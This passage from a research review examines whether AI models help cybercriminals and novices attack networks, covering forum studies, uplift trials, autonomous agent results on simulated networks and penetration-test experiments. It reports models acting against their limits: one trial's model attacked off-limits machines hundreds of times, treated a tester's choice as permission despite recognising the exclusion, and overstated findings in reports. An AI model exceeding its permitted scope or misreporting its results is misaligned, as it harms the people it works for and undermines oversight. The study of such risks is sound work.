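Later investigations found a similar gap between the advertising and the product. The Record reports that newer versions of WormGPT are adaptations of existing models. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a subscription service for criminals that turned out to be renting a mainstream model. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a forum review by the security company ReliaQuest, found that most criminals would rather misuse existing models than build their own.

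The security company Sophos is more worried. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports Sophos's findings on a service that appeared in August 2026 for $35 to $75 a month. The seller claimed the model was proprietary, but Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is an adapted open-weight model from Alibaba. When Sophos asked for a program to control someone else's computer, the service supplied code, which the researchers did not run. Sophos concludes that such services give less skilled people abilities once limited to experienced developers. Untested code is weak evidence for this, since beginners in Talos's logs got stuck even with code that ran.

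Safeguards on mainstream chatbots seem to have had some effect. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Members could avoid this problem by running models themselves, but those models were slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues argue that the safeguards won't stop a determined attacker but do make it harder for beginners to misuse chatbots on a large scale.

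Cisco Talos took nearly the opposite view, that safeguards accomplished little in the activity it examined. The two groups of researchers probably saw different people, since someone who gives up after a few refusals may complain on a forum but won't leave months of attack logs for Talos to find. The forum complaints also predate improvements in the models people can run themselves.

### Whether a model can replace the community

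Forum members sometimes assess schemes and techniques for newcomers. In a discussion of AI-generated influencers, one member bet that if 5,000 people copied the scheme, 4,995 would fail. Another mocked a method for disguising malware with a model's help, joking that an analyst facing such work could go home after an hour. These judgements are rough, but they draw on experience of what works and are much more pessimistic than the models' estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' tests.

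Forum advice is also biased, because sellers want customers. A participant in the influencer discussion warned that some people who fail at a scheme pose as gurus and pretend it worked. A newcomer may get a more honest answer from a model that has nothing to sell, even if that answer is too optimistic.

Hughes and colleagues think people overstate the role of chatbots as hacking instructors, because newcomers value companionship and a shared identity as much as the knowledge. "I come here for human interaction," one forum member wrote. Collier makes the same point in Futurism's *Honor Among Thieves*, calling the forums "essentially social spaces" whose members hate seeing others use AI there.

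This is good evidence about why people stay on forums but weaker evidence about how they learn, because someone who only wants an answer can ask a chatbot and never post. Forum members also complained of falling traffic and blamed Google's AI summaries, so newcomers may already be getting answers from AI to some of the questions they used to ask each other. The beginner who breached 14 companies asked his AI agent whether an attack had any chance of working, a question he might have asked on a forum a few years earlier.

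A model could therefore answer forum members' questions without giving them a place to belong. The community would be harder to replace as a source of recent, unpublished experience, such as which schemes have stopped making money or which sellers cheat their customers. The study did not compare people who learned from forums with people who learned from models, so it doesn't show how much these differences matter.

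### What silence on the forums means

Much of the study's case rests on what forum members did not discuss. Hughes and colleagues found almost no talk of agents running criminal businesses, and no serious malware or tools for sale with a built-in model. But the most capable groups don't post on open forums. The study's data, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out closed groups and larger operations, so it would not have included GTG-1002.

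They reply that useful discoveries spread. If AI had transformed cybercrime elsewhere, they would expect people to be selling tools, services and tutorials on the forums. Forum members also had good reason to boast, since a repeatable way of gaining skills with AI would have brought them status and customers.

The argument is stronger for specialised tools than for mainstream agents, because there is little to sell when anyone can subscribe to the product. For example, when forum members in the study asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents. The forums did have a lively trade in accounts for mainstream chatbots, which is what one would expect if members found the standard products good enough.

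Forum members may also stop discussing a technique because it works. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that members had worked out how to do it. The researchers found early reports of success with article writing but none with malware, so they have some reason to interpret silence differently in the two cases. But someone who succeeded with an agent and never posted about it would look the same in this data as someone who never tried one.

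Forum talk may also lag behind practice. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. Only 0.30 percent of posts and comments mentioned AI, and 62 percent of those mentions were in the hacking community. AI first came up 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the community for attacking banks, and 27 months after in the one for laundering money. These delays are rough estimates, because the two communities mentioned AI only eight times in total. Sundriyal and colleagues say their data can't show whether AI is of little use for attacking banks and laundering money, will arrive later, or is already something operators prefer not to discuss.

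### The forums in 2026

The most serious limitation is that the main sample ends in December 2025, before the firewall campaign and most of the cases in which an agent did nearly all of a beginner's work. Hughes and colleagues say there was no evidence of major disruption up to the end of 2025, but acknowledge that 2026 could be different. In a University of Edinburgh statement about the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, their message to industry is "don't panic yet". They are more worried about companies adopting AI systems that are easy to attack.

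A later update extended the data to 10 July 2026 and brought the total to 175,290 threads. The seven extra months added about 77,000 threads, compared with 98,000 in the previous three years. Changes in what the archive collected may explain part of the increase. Mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026.

The abstract of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* also changed. In the version accepted for a June 2026 workshop, it ended by suggesting that even complaints about the "vibercriminal" might overstate the disruption. The updated abstract instead describes "an intensification and scaling" of existing criminal services, with the most disruptive uses in logistics and automation. The change is small, and the paper's conclusion still contains the older sentence.

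Sophos published its own forum research in June 2026, according to Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*. It describes more activity than Hughes and colleagues found in the earlier period:

| | Hughes and colleagues, to December 2025 | Sophos, mainly early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing advice on using models | Mostly ways around safeguards | Also templates, workflows and lessons learned |
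| AI tools for sale | Dark chatbots, but no serious malware with a model built in | Many tools advertised as using AI, with untested claims |
| Fears about jobs | Legitimate programming work | Criminal work such as writing malware |

Sophos' *AI in the underground* selected posts to show the range of activity without counting how common each kind was, so some of the difference may come from the method. Sophos also found that sellers often used AI as a marketing label for tools that offered convenience rather than new abilities. Some forum members doubted Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model's hacking ability, while others speculated about what they could do with such models.

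Customers who can get a model to write their scripts have less need to pay a programmer. Sophos reports that criminals worry about losing work this way, but it gives no figures for lost work. It also found that since January 2026 more people had been offering to hire or team up with specialists who could use AI for them. The people making these offers evidently didn't think a model alone could replace the expertise they lacked. Sophos also describes a "knowledge gap" in which members rely on each other for help with setting up and using AI, so AI may be giving them a new subject to teach even as it replaces their help with some of the old ones.

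By October, a market of the kind Hughes and colleagues had looked for was starting to appear. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums and a 67 percent rise in talk about agents. The tool runs on stolen access to AI models. The advertisement doesn't show that the tool works or that beginners can use it. But Hughes and colleagues argued that real gains would produce tools for sale, and by that test the case for disruption is stronger than it was in 2025.

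## A randomised trial with 157 people, and the same tasks given to agents

Unlike chat logs, banned accounts and forum posts, a randomised trial can measure uplift directly, because chance decides who gets the model. RAND ran one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with a chatbot did not do clearly better at hacking than people without one. Four weeks later, RAND reported that AI agents had solved all the same tasks with very little human help.

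### Novices and technical users with a chatbot

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants stood in for attackers below expert level, and RAND sorted them into skill tiers, from novices to technical users, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. (*Beyond Automation* (2026), a trial with penetration testers, covers more skilled people.) Half of RAND's participants could use AI, and the other half, in control groups, could not. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked as chatbots, so participants had to carry out the advice themselves.

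The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three chains, each covering a whole attack, and participants had eight hours to work on them. On RAND's scale, even an OC1 attacker has several days.

Nearly everyone failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues report that the estimated effects on chain completion were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier, and call the evidence that novices gained more "limited".

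AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step. That is a form of substitution, since the novices lacked those basics. But it probably matters little to an established threat group, whose members learned the basics long ago. It matters more for how many people start hacking and how soon they give up. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, and AI developers to avoid enabling new ones.

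Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either. They include only people who finished, so they may understate the benefit of AI.

The models refused at least one request from half of the participants who could use them. Of the participants who were refused, 40 percent (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with working safeguards, and the same models might have helped more without them. The beginner who breached 14 companies met very few refusals, so refusals may have slowed the participants more than they slow some real attackers.

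### What a trial of this size can rule out

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. A difference that does not meet this threshold may still be real, and small trials often miss real differences.

In the earlier invented example, a model raises beginners' success rate from 20 to 30 percent. A trial that splits 157 people evenly would find a significant difference only about 30 percent of the time. The trial would need nearly 600 people to find it 80 percent of the time. But if the model raised the success rate from 20 to 50 percent, a trial with 157 people would almost always detect it. RAND's results are therefore good evidence against a very large uplift across all participants, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

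The estimates for novices are less certain because they are based on fewer people. Suppose that half of the participants were novices, split into two groups of 39, and that 15 finished the easiest chain with AI and eight without. The uplift would be 18 points, as in the trial, but the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, would run from about −2 to 38 points. The model could therefore slightly lower the success rate or nearly triple it. The gap between 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates. With groups of that size, its margin of error would be close to 30 points either way.

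The harder chains are more informative, because almost nobody finished them. If 78 people with AI tried a chain and none succeeded, the true success rate would probably be below 4 percent. So the chatbots of 2025 almost certainly could not get most non-experts through a hard attack in a day. They could still have made a difference in the real world, where many people may try. If a model raised the success rate from zero to 2 percent, a trial this size could easily miss the change, but 200 of every 10,000 would-be attackers would succeed.

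All-or-nothing scoring also hides partial progress. A participant who completes the first half of a hard chain with a model's help, but would have got nowhere without it, counts as a failure in both cases. A threat group could still use that progress by giving the half-finished attack to a more skilled colleague.

### The same challenges, without the participants

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retested the challenges with Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. People supervised the agent, mostly to deal with frozen processes.

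| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with AI | An agent, with light supervision |
| Models | Five models from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |

The $20 is 2 percent of the maximum budget for an OC1 operation on RAND's scale. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that fairly technical people could not carry out with a chatbot in 2025. They expect that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. Such novices used to need a more skilled programmer to prepare the attack code.

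In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers' agents could do the same with systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. Because of this reuse, the second model's time and cost don't measure what it would have needed on a fresh target.

### Model, agent or missing people

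The retest changed the model, the way it worked and the role of people all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

Newer models were better. The AI Security Institute compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Each model had the same computing budget and worked alone, so differences in users' skill did not affect the results. On average, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8.

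Only part of that improvement happened between the trial and the retest. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute of the length of hacking task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model could complete with 80 percent reliability. The estimate was that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in the six months from August 2025 to February 2026. That would be enough to bring some of RAND's challenges within reach, but nobody has published how long a human expert would take on each of them.

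The move from chatbot to agent probably mattered at least as much for novices, who would no longer have to follow the advice and interpret the errors themselves. An agent can also make hundreds of attempts in the time a person needs for a few. Two more tests would help to separate the effects, one giving the challenges to the 2025 models as agents and the other giving novices the newer models as chatbots.

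More computing can also make up for some of a user's lack of skill. In the institute's comparison, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular expertise to get this gain. A threat group with money but no specialists could therefore buy some of the progress it would otherwise have to hire people to make.

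The third change is that the retest had no human participants. RAND's claim about novices assumes they would install the agent, give it sensible instructions and leave it alone while it worked. The beginner who breached 14 companies and SOCRadar's unskilled operator make this plausible, but both chose to attack and kept going, so they don't show what share of novices would succeed.

A hacking competition comes closer to comparing people with and without agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams worked without them. About 73 percent of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the others, and the AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. A 27-point gap between groups this large is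 very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the teams chose whether to compete with AI, and people who can connect an agent to a competition platform may be better hackers to begin with. RAND's smaller trial avoids this problem by assigning people at random.

If novices could get the retest's results, their success rate on the hardest challenges would rise by nearly 100 percentage points, since almost none of them succeeded without AI. An expert who could have solved the challenges anyway would only save time. So on tasks that an agent can finish alone, the user's skill makes little difference to the result. This is a much stronger form of substitution than the trial found.

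Testing this on people is slow, and the models in RAND's trial were already out of date when the results came out. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about such trials and describes partial solutions, including standard sets of tasks and testing systems that keep track of versions. RAND reused its own fixed set of challenges, which researchers could rerun in less than a day.

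### Why capture-the-flag scores mislead

Capture-the-flag challenges are useful because they are cheap to run and have a clear result, but the strongest models now solve most of them. When the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it solved 73 percent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute warns that even these challenges test particular skills separately, while a real attack can involve dozens of linked steps across many machines.

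An agent can score high on single tasks and still have a low success rate on a long attack. If a failure at any step ended the attack, an agent that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete a 32-step attack only about 19 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish about 72 percent of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are too low, but they show how a small gain in reliability can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

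Scores also stop distinguishing between models once they get close to 100 percent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 100 percent of Irregular's small network-attack challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94 percent. The gap was much larger on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

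These challenges also make persistence look more useful than it is in real attacks. Every challenge has a solution, so giving up is always a mistake, and failed attempts only waste time. Real attackers sometimes face targets they can't breach, and every failed attempt may alert the defenders. The security tester in Talos's logs responded to failure by asking for larger batches of password guesses, which makes more sense in a game than in an attack.

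### From small networks to a harder one

Simulated networks, which the AI Security Institute calls cyber ranges, avoid some of these problems. They require a model to plan an attack, combine many steps and recover when a step fails. The 32-step network, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences and contains a route that the testers planted.

The best run by any of the seven models in the institute's comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly six hours for those steps, out of an estimated 14 for the whole attack. The run therefore covered 69 percent of the steps but only about 43 percent of the expert time, because the remaining steps would take about three times as long on average.

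Two months after the newest model in that comparison came out, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish. It finished in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, which says a human would need around 20 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in two of ten. With so few attempts, this difference is very weak evidence that Mythos Preview is the better model.

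The institute then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, has stronger security controls, and contains no planted route. The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives further details of the runs:

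| Model | Simulated network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes out of 12 leave some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would achieve this about one time in 20. Even so, GPT-6 Astra succeeded far more reliably than anything did on the easier network in the spring. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

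The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, both within an OC1 budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The useful comparison for that time would be with human attackers on the same network. Thesis9 notes that some reports instead compared it with the five months it took to build Zero Energy. That is misleading, because building a network and breaking into it are different jobs.

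According to the institute, both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools instead of only applying known techniques, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. This ability to improve capabilities during an attack matters for whether models can replace a group's own specialists. The attacker in the 2026 firewall campaign could not do this, even with models, when a target differed from the plan.

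The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no login credentials. The institute says they effectively started with a foothold in the network, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. The next version will test the two separately. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so it has fewer ways in but less to search. The models had no internet access.

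The institute also switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking, so an ordinary user of these models should not expect the same results. It still calls its findings "a floor" for what the models can do.

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two results do not necessarily conflict. Zero Energy follows many standard security practices, but Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly, and its tests may not have given the model a similar head start.

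### Active defenders and the choice of target

None of these tests included a security team that could notice an attack and respond. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it. Sperisen and colleagues think that realistic tests now need active defenders, although such tests would cost more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which attack-only tests don't measure.

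There is some evidence that agents are worse at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 52 percent of the evasion challenges, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same period, success in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 percent. These percentages don't measure the chance of escaping detection in a real network, but if the same pattern holds there, the newest models would help spies less than criminals who don't mind being noticed.

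*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. By September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This was before the Zero Energy results, and attacks may rise later. The lack of a comparable rise may also mean that technical skill was not the main thing holding attackers back, as Hughes and colleagues argued about criminal businesses.

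The people and agents in these studies also did not choose their own goals. RAND chose the targets in both the trial and the retest, and the AI Security Institute gave its models an objective. An agent that can solve every challenge it is given may still be poor at deciding which company is worth attacking, what to steal or how to profit from it. In GTG-1002's espionage campaign, people made most of those decisions.

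The tests also largely left out judging whether a goal is feasible. RAND's participants knew that each challenge had a solution. Zero Energy came closer, because its designers hadn't planted a route and the models had to find out whether one existed. But the Astra models always found one, so their successes don't show whether they would recognise a target they couldn't breach. A test of capability assessment would mix targets that a model can breach with ones that it can't, ask for a forecast before each attempt, and count the losses from failed attacks, much as Barkan and colleagues did with programming contracts. It would also have to give people the same choices with and without a model, since a group's own targeteer may be overconfident too.

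## Penetration testers working with and without a model

A penetration tester starts with a network and a list of permitted targets, without knowing which weaknesses exist or whether they lead to further access. The tester has to decide which directions are worth pursuing, when to give one up, and whether the evidence supports a conclusion. These decisions are closer to capability assessment than anything in a capture-the-flag challenge. In *Beyond Automation*, a trial published in November 2026, testers with a model made nearly three times as many valid findings as testers without one. Far more of the testers with a model reached the internal part of the network, but most of them also attacked machines that were off limits.

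### What testers already use models for

The researchers first surveyed 167 people with testing experience, typically about three years. In the previous year, 95 percent had used AI tools for testing. When finding weaknesses and choosing a direction of attack, 93 percent used a model in more than a quarter of cases, but only 44 percent thought it could do this work with little or no checking.

Even if AI had the technical ability to carry out a whole test alone, 85 percent of the survey's respondents would keep a person involved. Of these, 66 percent wanted someone to control risks and keep the test within safe limits, while 41 percent wanted someone to make attack decisions and understand the target. Controlling risks and staying within limits probably matters less to criminals, who have no authorised scope to follow. The respondents were volunteers, almost all in mainland China, so the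 figures may not hold elsewhere.

### Twenty pairs on the same network

For the trial, the researchers recruited 40 testers, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with a model through a general-purpose coding agent. The other could not use any language model. In 13 of the 20 pairs, both testers had at least a sustained record of independent testing, so the trial mostly measures how much a model helps people who are already skilled.

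Each tester had eight hours on a separate copy of the same network and started with one internet address and a list of permitted targets. One zone of the network faced the internet, and testers had to break into it before they could reach the three internal zones.

The researchers split each tester's report into separate findings, removed duplicates and checked the rest against records of the test. A finding had to demonstrate a distinct security result, so copying more data from a database the tester already controlled did not count. Findings earned 1 point for information with no proven harm, 2 for a minor weakness, 3 for limited impact, 5 for substantial unauthorised access and 8 for complete control of a system. Two experts rated the 128 distinct findings independently and agreed on 115 of them, and a third helped settle the rest.

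| | With a model | Without a model | Model alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average number of systems with a finding | 5.7 | 2.6 | Not given |
| Testers with a finding on an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | None |
| Testers who acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

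In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the model had a higher score and more findings. If the model made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials. The model also raised the share of testers who reached internal systems by 50 percentage points, although with so few people the true difference could be between about 25 and 75 points.

RAND's trial found no clear uplift, but it tested chatbots with less skilled people and used a different scoring method, so the two results are hard to compare.

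Nearly all the difference in the number of systems with findings comes from whether testers got inside. The 13 testers who got inside with a model had findings on an average of 7.8 systems, and the three who got inside without one averaged 8.0. Those three may have been unusually good, so the model could still have helped an ordinary tester after getting inside.

The highest individual score was 158, from a tester without a model, while the best score with a model was 135. Testers without a model also made 16 findings that nobody using a model made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. The model seems to have led people to the same route, since 12 of the 13 who got inside with its help used the same entry point. Two of the three who got in without it used a route that never worked for anyone with a model.

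### Where people still supplied the judgement

When the researchers ran the model alone, it scored higher than the average tester in either group but gained no foothold on an internal machine. It kept working on one external system. When one tester's model stalled on the same system, the tester told it to try another and then got inside.

The model's failure alone is limited evidence for the value of human judgement, because it had only one run. Seven of the 20 testers with a model also failed to get inside. If the model alone had the same chance of success as the 20 testers, a single run would still fail 35 percent of the time. Stronger models have also broken through the Zero Energy network alone, though with a head start.

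The records of what people did are more informative. All 20 testers began by giving the model the whole task, but they stepped in 1,131 times, with a median of 44 times each, or about once every 11 minutes. The researchers classified these interventions by purpose, and some had more than one:

| What the tester did | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Chose a target, method or next step | 544 |
| Set a limit or stopped the work | 243 |
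| Supplied information | 196 |
| Approved a proposal or let the work continue | 193 |
| Asked for information or a check | 146 |
| Pointed out an error | 40 |

When testers intervened, they mostly gave the model direction. Just over half of the interventions came when the model had paused for a reply, and testers then chose the next step about twice as often as they simply gave approval. They intervened most often after gaining some access, while trying to extend the attack. They rarely pointed out errors, either because the model made few or because they missed them.

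The model continued along the same attack path after 65 percent of all interventions. It changed or added a path after 45 percent of interventions that gave directions or set limits, compared with 16 percent of the others.

In one test, the model reported that it had run out of attacks to try. The tester told it to search more widely, and it found another foothold and reached the internal network. In a different test, the model had a foothold but reported no workable way further in, and the tester accepted this and stopped. Both tests used the same network as the 16 testers who got inside, so workable routes existed. Models in the earlier experiments mostly overestimated their chances, but here the model underestimated them, and a group that relied on its assessment would have stopped too soon.

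The testers were sometimes wrong too. One directed the model to the route that had worked for two people without a model, but the attempt failed, and the model then got inside another way. In another test, the model corrected the tester's misreading of how the network was connected.

Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.70). The interventions may not have raised their scores, because an attack that is going well gives testers more to decide. One tester scored 126 with 27 interventions, while another scored 135 with 83 interventions and about a third as much computing.

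### Unreliable reports and ignored limits

All 20 testers with a model used it to help write their reports, and reviewers rejected 25.5 percent of the findings in those reports. Judging from the published averages, they also rejected about 19 percent of the findings from testers without a model. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Some of the rejected findings were genuine results that didn't count as separate findings, so neither percentage measures how often testers made false claims.

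The larger problem was that testers with a model submitted 411 findings for review, compared with 139 from the others, so reviewers had to reject about 105 instead of 27. In one report, the model wrongly described a suspected weakness as a successful account takeover. Another report attributed stolen passwords to the wrong machine, which could send an attacker back to a system that never held them. Models also left out earlier results after long sessions, and two testers recovered some of these by asking for a check.

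The model also did not reliably stay within the permitted scope. Four testers accounted for 87 percent of the 505 forbidden actions, but even excluding those four and their partners, 11 of 16 testers with a model went out of scope, compared with two of 16 without one. In one case, the model offered a forbidden network as an option and the tester selected it. The model treated this as permission and carried on even after recognising that the original instructions excluded that network. In another case, it refused to test forbidden networks but did so later in the same run.

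A criminal would break no agreement by attacking an extra network, but an espionage group could lose its access if its agent probed a closely watched system it had been told to leave alone. The testers were present throughout and could stop the model at any time, so human supervision evidently isn't enough to prevent this.

### How far the result carries over to attackers

The model was not the strongest available, and the researchers chose it partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised tests. The trial therefore leaves out much of the difficulty that RAND's participants had with refusals. A stronger model might have produced a larger uplift or needed less direction. Using the model cost about $7.50 per tester, or 5 percent of each tester's $150 payment.

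The comparison may overstate the uplift for a threat group that already uses an older model. If the testers resembled the survey's respondents, nearly all of them normally worked with AI, so those without it were working without a tool they were used to.

The testers were also working lawfully for a fixed fee, so they had no financial reason to keep going after a setback. They did not choose the victim, and the study describes no security team watching for them. The trial covered only one network, where most successes with a model came through a single entry point. The gain could have been much smaller on a network without that weakness.

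### Whether novices or experts gain more

*Beyond Automation* does not report whether its less experienced testers gained more than the others. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for reverse engineering in *Decompiling the Synergy*. They had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse one program with a model and another without, and measured each person's rate of understanding by scoring their written explanation and dividing the score by the minutes taken. With a model, the novices' rate rose by about 98 percent, to roughly the experts' level, while the experts' rate hardly changed.

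Experts with a model were much faster than those without one on several standard algorithms, but slower on two parts written specially for the program. Three participants reported a weakness that a model had suggested but that did not exist, and they spent far longer than average on that code.

The study used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) later tested nine models, working alone as agents, on the same two programs. Three of the models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, performed about as well as the top human analysts. A novice might now do best by giving a model the whole job when the program is this small, though larger programs can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once.

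The evidence from competitions is more mixed. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 people through a 24-hour university contest in which all of them could use an AI assistant. The highest scorers generally knew both security and AI well. Of those who knew little about security but a lot about AI, 64 percent still achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85 percent of those with neither kind of knowledge solved at most one challenge. Skill with AI seems to have made up for missing expertise, but the researchers measured that skill by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so it may partly reflect security experience.

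On harder challenges, people with little security knowledge often gave the assistant too little context and then kept working on a solution that could not succeed. Participants at every level usually ran the assistant's suggestions straight away and rejected fewer than 1 percent of its commands and code after reading them. The best autonomous agent would have come second in the contest.

In the larger 2025 contest between teams with and without AI, the size of the advantage depended on how the organiser measured it. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives these figures:

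| | All teams | Top 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate with AI, relative to teams without | 3.2 times | 1.69 times |
| Speed with AI, relative to teams without | 1.4 times | 4.1 times |

AI seems to have increased the number of challenges solved more for weaker teams, and speed more for stronger teams. The first difference is partly arithmetic, because teams that already solve many challenges have less room to multiply that number. SecurityBrief UK reports that lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5 percent slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

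The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, and the best with AI solved 32. However, the side without AI had eight times as many active teams, which gave it many more chances to include an exceptional one.

Higher-ranked teams were also more likely to register AI agents at Hack The Box's 2026 competition for company security teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had registered an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75, according to the organiser's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. The organiser notes that this does not prove the agents caused the better results. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2 percent of all correct answers, though people may also have used AI through their own accounts.

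## Estimates of how much models raise the expected damage

A trial can show that a model raises someone's chance of getting into a system, but not how much more damage attackers will do in a year. That damage also depends on how many people attack, how often they try, and how much each success costs the victim. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to combine these quantities in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report by the research organisation SaferAI. They estimate that the models of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of nine attack scenarios. They did not find that weak attackers consistently gain more than strong ones.

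### Savings instead of damage

An earlier framework from Google DeepMind (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) examined how much AI reduces the resources an attacker needs. Its researchers used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to identify typical kinds of attack. According to the SaferAI team's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), experts then identified the bottlenecks, which are steps that take at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources, and the DeepMind researchers measured how much AI reduced what those steps required.

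Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 for one step and $5,000 for another. A model that halves the cost of the $60,000 step saves 30 percent of the total, while a model that makes the $5,000 step free saves 5 percent.

Estimating cost savings works well for amplification but less well for substitution, because a group that cannot do a step has no cost to reduce, unless the analyst counts the price of hiring someone to do it. A saving is also weak evidence of added damage, since a group might spend the money on attacking more victims or keep it.

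### Nine scenarios and one product

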